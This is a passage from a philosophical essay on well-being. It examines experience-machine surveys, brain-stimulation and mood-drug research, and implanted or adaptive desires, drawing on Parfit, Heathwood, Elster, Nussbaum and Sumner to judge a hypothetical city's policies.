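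### Do philosophers answer more reliably?

Some philosophers respond to such findings with the "expertise defence", which holds that their training makes them better than laypeople at judging imaginary cases. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested this with several versions of the machine. Earlier studies had found that some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Löhr found that philosophers' answers were also inconsistent, only slightly less so than laypeople's.

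Philosophers were no better than laypeople at accepting the story. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople rejected or embellished some part of it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the choice was supposed to concern only the philosopher's own good.

A person can reasonably refuse for herself and advise a stranger to accept, since she may love her own family and know nothing of the stranger's. But the study makes it hard to dismiss the surveys on the ground that most participants were amateurs. It also makes the 77 per cent in the PhilPapers Survey less impressive, especially as many philosophers first read about the machine in a textbook that included the conclusion they were supposed to draw.

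De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks status quo bias is part of the explanation and adds risk aversion. He also points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life, who find meaning and fulfilment there. These users are in one respect a better guide to life on a machine than any story, because they have tried something like it. However, they know their world is virtual and can log off.

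### What people mean by "happy"

In an experiment on the word "happy", Sven Nyholm described a doctor called Richard to 182 undergraduates. In one version Richard treats war victims for the Red Cross, and in the other he conducts executions and painful experiments in a Nazi death camp. Nyholm described Richard's feelings in the same words both times: he is sometimes pleased and sometimes upset, but deeply fulfilled by what he considers important work. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi.

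In *The Good in Happiness* (2014), Phillips, Nyholm and Liao gave all participants the same story about a gay man. Those who thought his life immoral rated his happiness at 3.83 on average, and the others rated it at 5.02. Because everyone read the same story, differences in wording can't explain the gap, but participants who disapproved of the man may also have imagined him as more troubled.

Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues addressed that possibility in *True Happiness* (2017) and found that differences in what participants believed about a person's psychological state could not explain the effect of morality on judgements of happiness. The effect also appeared among academics, including researchers who study happiness. An earlier experiment by Phillips and colleagues found no comparable effect on judgements of unhappiness, so people do not simply give lower ratings to everything about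 a life they dislike.

If moral disapproval can lower ratings of happiness, it can presumably lower ratings of well-being too. That supports the hedonist's suspicion that people who pity the deceived businessman are partly reacting to how badly others treated him. But the effect on happiness ratings also shows that ordinary speakers, unlike hedonists and most psychologists, do not always use "happy" to describe only a state of mind.

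Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron compared several such expressions in *Happiness and Well-Being: Is It All in Your Head?* They found that a person's psychological state had far more influence than outside circumstances on whether people called her happy, said she was doing well or said she had a good life. Circumstances made little difference to "happy" but did affect the other two judgements. Most laypeople therefore seem to think that well-being depends mainly, but not entirely, on a person's state of mind. That fits the answers about Boris, where many people accepted giving up reality for a large gain in pleasure, but almost nobody accepted it without any gain.

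### From what people choose to what is good for them

Surveys can show how widespread an intuition is and what changes it. Given their results, it is no longer reasonable to say that the vast majority of people prefer reality to pleasure, since the answer depends heavily on how much pleasure is at stake, who is choosing and which relationships they would lose. The evidence supports much better the claim that reality matters to people at all.

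Neither finding settles what is good for anyone. Bramble's and Lin's versions of the argument have no premise about what people would choose, so surveys affect them only indirectly, by giving reasons to trust or distrust the intuitions behind their premises. Even if everyone preferred something, it might not benefit them, as Silverstein's example of smokers illustrates.

Answers may also change as technology does. In exploratory results from the same online survey, Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) found that people interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, as were people who had recently felt depressed. He had not yet corrected for the large number of traits he tested. If in fifty years nine people in ten would happily enter the machine, a hedonist would say that it had been good for people all along, and an objective-list theorist would say that it was still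 a poor life. Only a desire theory allows the change in attitude itself to make the machine better for them, and a desire theorist would then have to ask how they came to want it.

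## Drugs, electrodes and directly produced pleasure

Neuroscientists have been producing reward directly since the 1950s, whereas Nozick's machine remains hypothetical. In what is informally called wireheading, an electrode or a drug supplies the reward without the meal or achievement that it normally follows. Someone with an electrode in her brain can know where she is and why she feels as she does, so we can consider the value of her feeling separately from the harm of false belief. The same is true of a resident of the city with the drugged water who finds out about the drug and keeps drinking.

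### Rats and levers

James Olds, then at McGill University, discovered by accident that a rat will seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an implanted electrode while it roamed an open space, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats switch on the current themselves. The rats pressed a lever repeatedly, and their only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

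Olds soon called such sites "pleasure centers" and reported that a hungry rat often ignored food in favour of the current. But rats cannot describe their feelings, so he inferred their pleasure from their lever pressing. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) point out in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that Olds's last publication, in 1977, treated it as an open question whether these sites had pleasure in common.

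### What patients did and what they said

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in 1950. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with depression and epilepsy who was in police custody when he agreed to take part. Heath also wanted to make him heterosexual. According to Heath's figures, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his septal region 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion, and 1,500 and 900 times on two others. He protested whenever the staff took the button away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

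Other patients' reports were more mixed. In HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the neuroscientist José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were approaching orgasm, but he never reached one and was often impatient and anxious. Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two patients that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them kept pressing because it seemed to bring him close to a memory he could never quite recover.

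*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger as she turned up the current. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and tampered with the device to get more current. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. The habit led to attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back soon afterwards. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

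A later patient gave much more precise reports. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes his case, which comes from "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues. He was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had eased his symptoms. When his stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10.

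| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. The two men settled on 3 volts, which left both feelings roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought people should leave room for natural swings in mood. The patient eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

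Nothing in this man's life had changed between the first setting and the third, so his rating of 10 reflected the current, not his circumstances. But he was in an ordinary mood when he asked for more, so the request can't be dismissed as a product of euphoria. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial and that it was expensive.

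### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Kringelbach think most "pleasure electrodes" produced little pleasure. They divide reward into "liking" (the pleasure of getting something), "wanting" (the pull towards getting it) and learning (linking rewards to the cues that predict them). These usually occur together but depend on partly separate brain systems. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that scientists long associated with pleasure, mainly drives wanting.

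Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as newborn babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but they licked their lips at sweet food no more than before and sometimes showed signs of disgust. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes another experiment, in which Berridge activated rats' dopamine systems near a metal stick that gave them a mild shock, and they kept going back to touch it.

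Lip-licking is behaviour, so these experiments do not directly show what rats feel. For this reason, Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction rather than conscious pleasure. But there is similar evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as anyone else. In an experiment with cocaine users, one button delivered salt water and another a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were placebo and insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. When psychiatrists stimulated the nucleus accumbens in depressed patients, most couldn't tell whether the current was on. One suddenly remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and went to see it the next day.

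The distinction between wanting and liking matters most to hedonists. If a rat presses a lever 5,000 times an hour but doesn't enjoy the current, hedonism implies that the current does it no good. How strongly an animal or person seeks something is therefore poor evidence that it benefits them. If the city's residents started drinking more of the drugged water, the drug might have made them want it without making them enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge argue that in vulnerable people, repeated use of addictive drugs can increase wanting for years even while liking declines.

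Asking people how they feel is more informative than counting presses, but Berridge and Kringelbach suspect that reports can mislead too. Someone who feels an intense and unfamiliar eagerness may mistake it for pleasure. They call this a "sham reward" and think it may explain B-19, who is never quoted as saying that the stimulation felt good. The stimulation made him want sex and more of the stimulation, but it never replaced sex.

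The BBC goes too far in reporting that B-19 probably took no pleasure in the stimulation. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report pleasure and euphoria, based on what he told them and how he behaved. Heath was not a reliable observer, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data. But Heath's unreliability doesn't show that B-19 felt no pleasure.

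Other electrodes do seem to have made people feel good. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, quote a report on one of Delgado's epileptic patients, a normally reserved man who joked and sang loudly after stimulation. The German patient smiled and described being high, which also suggests real pleasure, although some of it may have been relief, since his anxiety disappeared at the same setting. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce pleasure.

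A drug that raises liking is at least biologically plausible. Injecting opioid drugs into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens at least doubles how much rats lick their lips at sweet tastes. A 2026 paper, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, maps a similar spot in that region. In people, *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018) reports that blocking opioid receptors reduced the pleasure of looking at erotic pictures. Drugging the water supply would improve people's mood only if the drug worked in a similar way.

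### Relieving an illness

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that making people happy is not her job. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0". Her first patient, in 2003, felt a sudden, great calm when the current came on, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished as soon as the current stopped. In patients who improved lastingly, the change came gradually over months and did not involve euphoria. Mayberg thinks depression is an active mental pain. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks it is mainly an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward system to treat it.

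On either view, successful treatment differs from a drug that keeps everyone at 9. A severely depressed man may feel nothing when his daughter recovers from a serious illness. His mood had stopped responding to his circumstances before any doctor intervened, and treatment can restore that response. A drug that kept him equally cheerful whether she recovered or died would remove it again. Many people seem to see this difference, since far more of Hindriks and Douven's respondents accepted a pill for better functioning than one for pleasant experiences.

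It is less clear how well brain stimulation relieves depression. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) tested Mayberg's approach in 90 patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. After six months, 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17 per cent of those whose devices were switched off. About half had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* that deep brain stimulation has only limited approval in psychiatry and remains experimental for many conditions. Nobody has come close to using it to produce lasting contentment in healthy people.

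### Becoming oneself on a drug

Far more people take antidepressants than have brain electrodes, and some say the drugs do more than relieve their symptoms. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes Tess, who became confident and sociable on Prozac. When she stopped taking it and her old personality returned, she told him she was not herself, even though she had been that way for most of her life.

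In *The Tyranny of Happiness* (1998), the philosopher Carl Elliott says he would be worried if Prozac changed his personality, even for the better, because the new one would not be his. He also worries about alienation, and imagines a suburban accountant who looks at his house and his lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. A doctor could treat the feeling as a symptom, but Elliott thinks it may be a sensible response to the accountant's life. If so, a drug that removed the feeling would also remove his reason to change anything.

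David DeGrazia replies to the first worry in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He describes Marina, who is not ill but wants to be more outgoing and decisive, and who thinks Prozac would get her there faster and more cheaply than therapy. Elliott's objection depends on the idea that her true self is already fixed and that she can only discover it or betray it. DeGrazia thinks people partly create themselves. If Marina has thought honestly about what kind of person she wants to be, the change is her own project, and the result can be as authentic as a change made through therapy.

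This seems right about Marina, and it explains how Tess could be more herself on the drug than off it. It can't be used to defend the waterworks, because residents who don't know about the drug are not creating themselves. It also doesn't answer Elliott's second worry, because the accountant could freely choose the drug, endorse the cheerful man he becomes and still have been right about the suburbs.

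Not all patients with brain implants react like Tess. Shaw and colleagues found that many struggle to say whether their improved self is authentic or artificial. Families sometimes mourn traits the patient is glad to lose. It is hard to know how common these reactions are, because only 12 of the 77 publications Shaw's team reviewed were interview studies or reported quantitative data. Some ethicists think earlier writers exaggerated the personality changes and overlooked how hard it ordinarily is to return to normal life after a long illness.

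### The case for engineering mood

Some philosophers would go well beyond treating illness. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient beings and replace it with lifelong well-being. People already differ greatly in how cheerful they naturally are, and few would say that a cheerful person's happiness is less valuable because it comes from their genes. Pearce sees no reason to leave temperament to chance.

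Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss", in which people still feel better or worse depending on what happens, but within a higher range. He does not want them to become like rats pressing a lever for pleasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's mood moves between 4 out of 10 on bad days and 8 on good ones. A drug that fixed it at 9 would make a quarrel with her brother feel no worse than a reconciliation. If the range instead moved up by two points, her mood would vary between 6 and 10, and the quarrel would still feel worse, so she would still have a reason to make up with him.

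In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem and they could alter their own minds at will. He points out that they could adjust their brains to stop feeling bored, but this would not make their lives more interesting. Bostrom thinks philosophers tend to underrate pleasure, and he puts it first among the things that could make such lives good. He then adds others, including appreciation of beauty, activities pursued for their own sake, and ties to a community. On his view, engineered pleasure can be a large part of a good life but is not enough by itself.

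### Whether feelings must fit their objects

The main objection is that feelings are responses to things and can fit those things or fail to. Fear fits danger, and grief fits the loss of someone loved. Pearce's gradients only partly meet this objection. The woman's moods would still be in the right order, but her worst day would now feel the way an average day used to, which seems the wrong way to feel at her brother's funeral.

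However, a feeling can be unfitting and still be good to have. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether one ought to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. A hostage may be better off calm than afraid, although fear fits her situation. To show that engineered happiness is worth less to the person who has it, a critic must also argue that pleasure benefits people less when it doesn't fit.

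An invented example gives that claim some support. A violinist injures her hand and can never play again, and a pill makes her as delighted by the news as she would have been by a triumphant concert. It is hard to believe that this delight is worth as much to her as delight in the concert would have been. But that doesn't make it worthless, and a pill that only kept her from despair would plausibly do her a great deal of good. Hedonists will add that people distrust her delight because someone who enjoys an injury may not look after it. The example leaves out this danger, but readers may still have it in mind.

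The objection also works better against some feelings than others. Delight at an injury is about the injury, and satisfaction with one's life is about that life, so both can fail to fit their objects. A generally good mood, such as waking up cheerful, is not about anything in particular, so there is nothing for it to fit.

### The verdict on the mood drug

The drug in the water improves the residents' mood and makes them judge their lives more favourably. If it acts on liking and not just on wanting, the better mood is a real benefit, as hedonists, desire theorists and most objective-list theorists can agree. The fitting objection gives little reason to discount a mood that isn't about anything. Residents who were depressed may gain most, if the drug restores their ability to respond to events.

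The higher judgement is worth less, because housing and health have not changed and, unless low spirits had been distorting the old answers, a 6 was the more accurate rating. Route (c) is therefore better for the residents than leaving them as they were, but not nearly as good as improving their conditions. The size of the gain depends on how the drug works. If it fixes everyone at 9, they lose the ability to be sad at a funeral and perhaps the motive to complain about a damp flat. They keep most of that ability and motive if the drug instead moves the whole range upwards, as Pearce proposes.

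## Desires that were implanted or shrunk to fit

The drug in the water changes how residents feel about their lives but not what they want from them. A city can also change what residents want. It can use schools to instil desires that are easy to fulfil, as in route (e), and campaigns to talk people out of desires that would be expensive to fulfil, as in route (d). Either way, people get more of what they want without anyone repairing their flats.

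Implanted and shrunken desires are a particular problem for desire theorists, who measure a life by the person's own desires, because changing the desires changes the measure. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would fulfil them, and a government could not use the theory to choose between policies.

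Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states the simplest version of the theory. Each fulfilled desire adds its strength to the value of a life, each unfulfilled desire subtracts its strength, and the value of the life is the total. Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count. Take again the resident with ten desires, six of them fulfilled, and give each desire a strength of 1:

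| What the city does | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Total | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | +2 | 60% |
| Talks her out of three unfulfilled desires | 6 | 1 | +5 | 86% |
| Talks her out of all four | 6 | 0 | +6 | 100% |
| Gives her what she wanted | 10 | 0 | +10 | 100% |
| Implants ten desires that it already fulfils | 16 | 4 | +12 | 80% |

On this theory, talking the resident out of her unmet desires removes the minuses from her score but adds no pluses, so it can raise her only to +6, while real improvements would bring her to +10. Implanting desires can raise her score without limit. Ten new wishes that the city can satisfy at no cost would put her at +12, even with her four original complaints unanswered.

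### Parfit's addict

Parfit uses a case of this sort against what he calls "Summative" theories, which add up desires. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he imagines telling a believer in such a theory that he is about to improve her life. He injects her with an addictive drug. From then on she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he gives her ample supplies for life. Neither the desire itself nor the injections are pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour. The rest of her day goes on as before.

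The woman Parfit imagines addicting to a drug would mildly prefer not to be an addict, because she dislikes the idea and has to remember to carry her supplies. If her morning desire for the drug has a strength of 10, her wish to be free of it has a strength of 3, and both count every day, the addiction adds 7 points a day. If her other desires come to 20 points on an ordinary day, then on this count Parfit has made her life 35 per cent better, and she gains 102,200 points over forty years. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong, and that one need not be a hedonist to agree.

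An obvious repair is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects it because it implies that agony is not bad for the person who suffers it. Someone in agony intensely desires not to be in that state, but she would certainly prefer not to have that desire, since without it she would not be in pain. The repair would therefore ignore her desire.

Parfit's own solution is to count only "global" desires, which are about a person's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's only global desire here is not to be addicted. Her morning cravings don't count, because she already considered them when she formed that preference. The theory then gives the answer Parfit wants. But Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, points out that the line between global and other desires is hard to draw. This morning's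 injection is also a part of the addict's life, and she could consider it as a whole.

Parfit has another argument for global theories. He compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living, in which each day brings a few small pleasures. On a summing theory the endless life is eventually better, but Parfit would prefer the fifty years. Heathwood defends summing. If an excellent life is made twice as long and each year 95 per cent as good, the total rises by a factor of 1.9. The longer life seems better, and so does each further life made the same way, until the years are hardly worth having. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood stops after 14 doublings and describes the years of the last life as only slightly good. By his own figures, they would still be almost half as good as at the start, and it would take about 90 doublings to get down to 1 per cent. The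 argument still works with 90 doublings, but readers then have to trust their judgement about lives far longer than the age of the universe.

Global theories also have trouble explaining what is good for people who have no view of their lives as a whole. Learning to speak is good for a baby, but a baby has no preference about what kind of life to lead. A summing theorist can explain the benefit by counting the desires that the child will later fulfil because she can speak.

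### Implanting the global desire too

Suppose Parfit's drug has a second ingredient that makes the addict strongly want to lead the life of someone with this daily need. She now looks back over her days, injections included, and would not change them.

Parfit needs a rule for such cases because he allows that people's preferences may depend on which life they lead. His example is an evening spent either reading *King Lear* or at a party. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home with the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening. The same rule favors addiction in the case of the improved drug. Without the injection, the woman prefers a life without addiction, with strength 3. With it, she prefers the addicted life, with a strength that the drug's maker can set at 8 or 80. The global theory therefore gives the answer that Parfit introduced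 it to avoid.

Heathwood describes a less outlandish version, the Brand-New Life. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that bores you. You will never see your family again. But he will also give you a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Far more of your desires will then be fulfilled than if you had stayed. Heathwood says he would not even contemplate accepting, even though he believes the new life would be better for him. He thinks refusing need not be irrational, because a person can have reasons to turn down what would be best for him.

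Judging every possible life by the person's actual desires would avoid this conclusion, but then someone who now prefers his usual dull dinners would be no better off for trying an unfamiliar cuisine he would love. The rule also makes the Brand-New Life worse than the old one for anyone who refuses it and better for anyone who accepts it. Counting only the desires people had before anyone interfered would remove that contradiction, but this rule can't be applied to children whose schools have conditioned them from birth, since they have no earlier desires.

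People can still engineer well-being under a global theory, but it is harder because they have to change what someone thinks of her whole life, not just her passing cravings. People use propaganda and schooling to try to do this.

### Urges and enthusiasms

Heathwood thinks that the addict example does not refute the summing theory. He doubts that anyone could strongly want something, know she was getting it, go on wanting it while she got it, and still feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, they are like a morning coffee, and the word "addiction" misleads readers by suggesting distress. The woman's wish to be rid of them would then resemble the guilt that people raised in a strict religion can feel about innocent pleasures.

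The research on wanting and liking makes Parfit's case less far-fetched than this suggests, since drugs can make people want something more while they enjoy getting it less. But Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, has a better reply. He distinguishes being merely disposed to go after something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction counts towards well-being. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees to be off, without any interest in hearing it. Turning on radios does that man no good. If the addict is like him, her morning 10 becomes a 0, and she ends up 3 points a day worse off if her wish to be free of the drug is heartfelt. But if the drug truly appeals to her, Parfit has done her a favour, as a friend might by introducing her to a new hobby.

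This deals convincingly with joyless compulsions. It does not rule out implanted enthusiasms, and Heathwood accepts that. He imagines an insomniac who watches a late-night commercial and comes to crave a vacuum-powered haircutting device. The insomniac gains nothing if the craving has gone by the time the device arrives, because a desire counts only if it lasts while its object is there. But if he is delighted with the device, he is better off, however dubious the advertising. Heathwood applies the same reasoning to brainwashing. He can make sense of calling a desire inauthentic only if this means that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires, in which case fulfilling it may well leave her worse off overall.

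By that standard, a brainwasher harms his victim if he implants a desire but leaves in place the desires that conflict with it. If he changes those too, Heathwood has no grounds to object on the victim's behalf. The same gap appears when desires shrink. A tenant who has stopped wanting a dry flat has no joyless urge to discount. She has lost an attraction, and a theory based only on the attractions people have can't account for that loss.

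### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences count, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call a desire that has shrunk or shifted in this way an adaptive preference.

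Elster thought it perfectly rational to deliberately train oneself to want what the world can give, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He called this character planning. The fox in the sour grapes fable makes no such decision, because his desires change without his noticing. Elster suggested that the two can be told apart because people who plan their characters tend to think more highly of what they can have, while people with sour grapes think less of what they can't.

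Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. For example, a tenant might say that the damp in her flat no longer bothers her, but keep her photographs in sealed boxes and refuse to let her daughter rent a flat like it. Her attitude to her own flat conflicts with her other attitudes to damp. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies a different mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. The tenant would make this mistake if she said she had the healthy home she always wanted, but now used "healthy" to mean only that nobody in it was seriously ill.

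Both diagnoses identify something wrong with the tenant's thinking, but they would miss a more thorough change. If the campaign had also altered her views about photographs and daughters, her preferences would be coherent again.

### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought the problem of adaptive preferences into development policy. Sen argued that people who have been poor or powerless for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measures of happiness or desire understate what they lack. He often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the widows, who were probably more deprived. The survey shows that self-reports can be badly misleading. It is weaker evidence that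 the widows' desires had changed, because they may have felt ill and thought it was not their place to say so.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women near Mahbubnagar in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they began to demand better. They may have been content before only because they knew of nothing else. But the programme also set out to change what people wanted, as the city's campaign does, so we cannot tell which attitude was right from which came later. The programme is justified because the women really were malnourished.

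In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines the preferences that should worry outsiders as those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that she would probably give up in better conditions. Khader does not assume that women with such preferences are irrational or unable to think for themselves. A wife who lets everyone else eat first may be making the best bargain open to her. The definition requires a standard of flourishing that does not depend on what people want, which a desire theorist cannot accept without giving up her theory.

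How serious a problem adapted desires pose for a summing theory, which measures well-being by adding up fulfilled desires, depends on how complete the adaptation is. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (Hawkins 2008) discusses Celie in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, who stays for years with a husband who beats her. Hawkins finds it implausible that fulfilling Celie's desire to stay does her any good. A summing theorist can at least agree that staying is bad for her overall, because Celie also desperately wants not to be beaten, and after she leaves she will have stronger desires and fulfil more of them.

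Life-satisfaction theorists have more difficulty with Celie. She is not satisfied, but she probably rates her life much higher than readers do, because her husband has convinced her that she is stupid and ugly, and she judges her life by what such a person can expect. Learning more about other women's marriages would not be enough to correct her rating. Hawkins notes that Celie could have left all along.

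### Adaptation worth keeping

Almost everyone's desires have adapted to something. A girl who wanted to be an astronaut becomes an engineer, loves the work and no longer minds not going to space. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify them by asking how the person herself appraises them. The engineer passes this test easily. But Celie might pass too in the early years of her marriage, because she would appraise her preference with the same low opinion of herself that produced it. If the test required reflection with full information about every alternative, the engineer would fail it too.

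Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. An invented example supports his argument. Two women eat too little at every meal and want no more. One used to want more but stopped when her husband refused to let her have it. The other could always have had more, but copied her mother's habits and never thought about it. Only the first woman's desire has shrunk to fit what she could get, yet eating too little seems equally bad for both.

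Dorsey's point matters most in the dispute about disability. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and many other people find this hard to believe. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that dismissing this testimony as adaptation assumes what it is supposed to show, that being disabled is bad for people. Without that assumption, there is no more reason to discount a deaf woman's satisfaction than a gay man's satisfaction with being gay in a country that treats gay people badly. The label "adapted" is also dangerously convenient, because it lets people treat the happiest testimony as the strongest evidence of adaptation.

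The comparison with Mahbubnagar shows when suspicion is reasonable. Malnutrition damages people whatever they think of it, and the women there changed their minds when they learned of alternatives. Disabled people usually know very well what other people can do, and those who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, unlike the people who doubt them. They also typically keep asking for things. A wheelchair user who is content with her body and furious about the lack of ramps has not shrunk her desires to fit what she can get.

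### Acceptance and resignation

Two more residents of the city gradually lose a desire. One is a man who can no longer run because of an incurable joint disease. He stops wanting to run and takes up coaching. The other is a woman who lives in a damp flat that her landlord could repair in a week. She stops wanting it dry. He seems wise and she seems resigned, although both have adapted and feel better for it.

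The cases differ mainly because the tenant's lost desire might still have helped her. It was making her miserable, but it might also have led her to complain, and a complaint might have got the wall repaired. The coach's desire could only have made him miserable. It also matters whether they can still recognise what is good for them. The coach would presumably take a cure if one appeared, whereas the tenant might turn down a dry flat and go on coughing. Refusing an offer does not always indicate resignation, however. A deaf person who turns down an implant may understand exactly what it would give her and prefer the life she has.

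Whether someone else caused the change makes less difference to the benefit than one might expect. A tenant who slowly comes to think of damp as normal has the same flat and the same cough as one whom a campaign has persuaded. But the cause matters a great deal to whether anyone wronged her, at least if the city owed her repairs and spent the money on posters instead. Outside influence should also make observers more suspicious. People left to themselves often give up desires they have no hope of fulfilling, whereas a campaigner chooses which desires other people give up and is likely to choose the ones that would have cost him money.

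### The verdict on lowered expectations

The campaign improves the residents' mood, and that is as real a benefit as it was with the drug. Some residents may benefit in other ways too. A man with an incurable illness, for example, is better off if he stops comparing every day with his former health, provided the campaign told him the truth about his chances.

The higher ratings, however, reflect a standard that the campaign has lowered, and residents now give a 9 by that standard. Parfit's global theory overstates the benefit, since the campaign works directly on people's verdicts about their lives as a whole. The simple sum does better because it ranks lowered expectations (+5 or +6) below better conditions (+10), which seems right. But it counts every abandoned complaint as a gain, which is often false for tenants whose flats could be repaired. Route (d) leaves tenants somewhat better off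 than they were at 6 if complaining would have achieved nothing, but the campaign has probably done them more harm than good if complaining would have got the damp repaired.

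## Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner identifies well-being with "authentic happiness", meaning a person's satisfaction with her life when that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. The information condition excludes satisfaction that depends on ignorance or error, such as that of a resident who has kept her standards but gives her life a 9 because she believes false news. The autonomy condition excludes satisfaction measured by standards that are not the person's own. This would exclude the satisfaction of a tenant who also gives her life a 9, but only after a campaign has talked her out of wanting a dry flat. She knows what her flat is like and judges it by a lowered standard.

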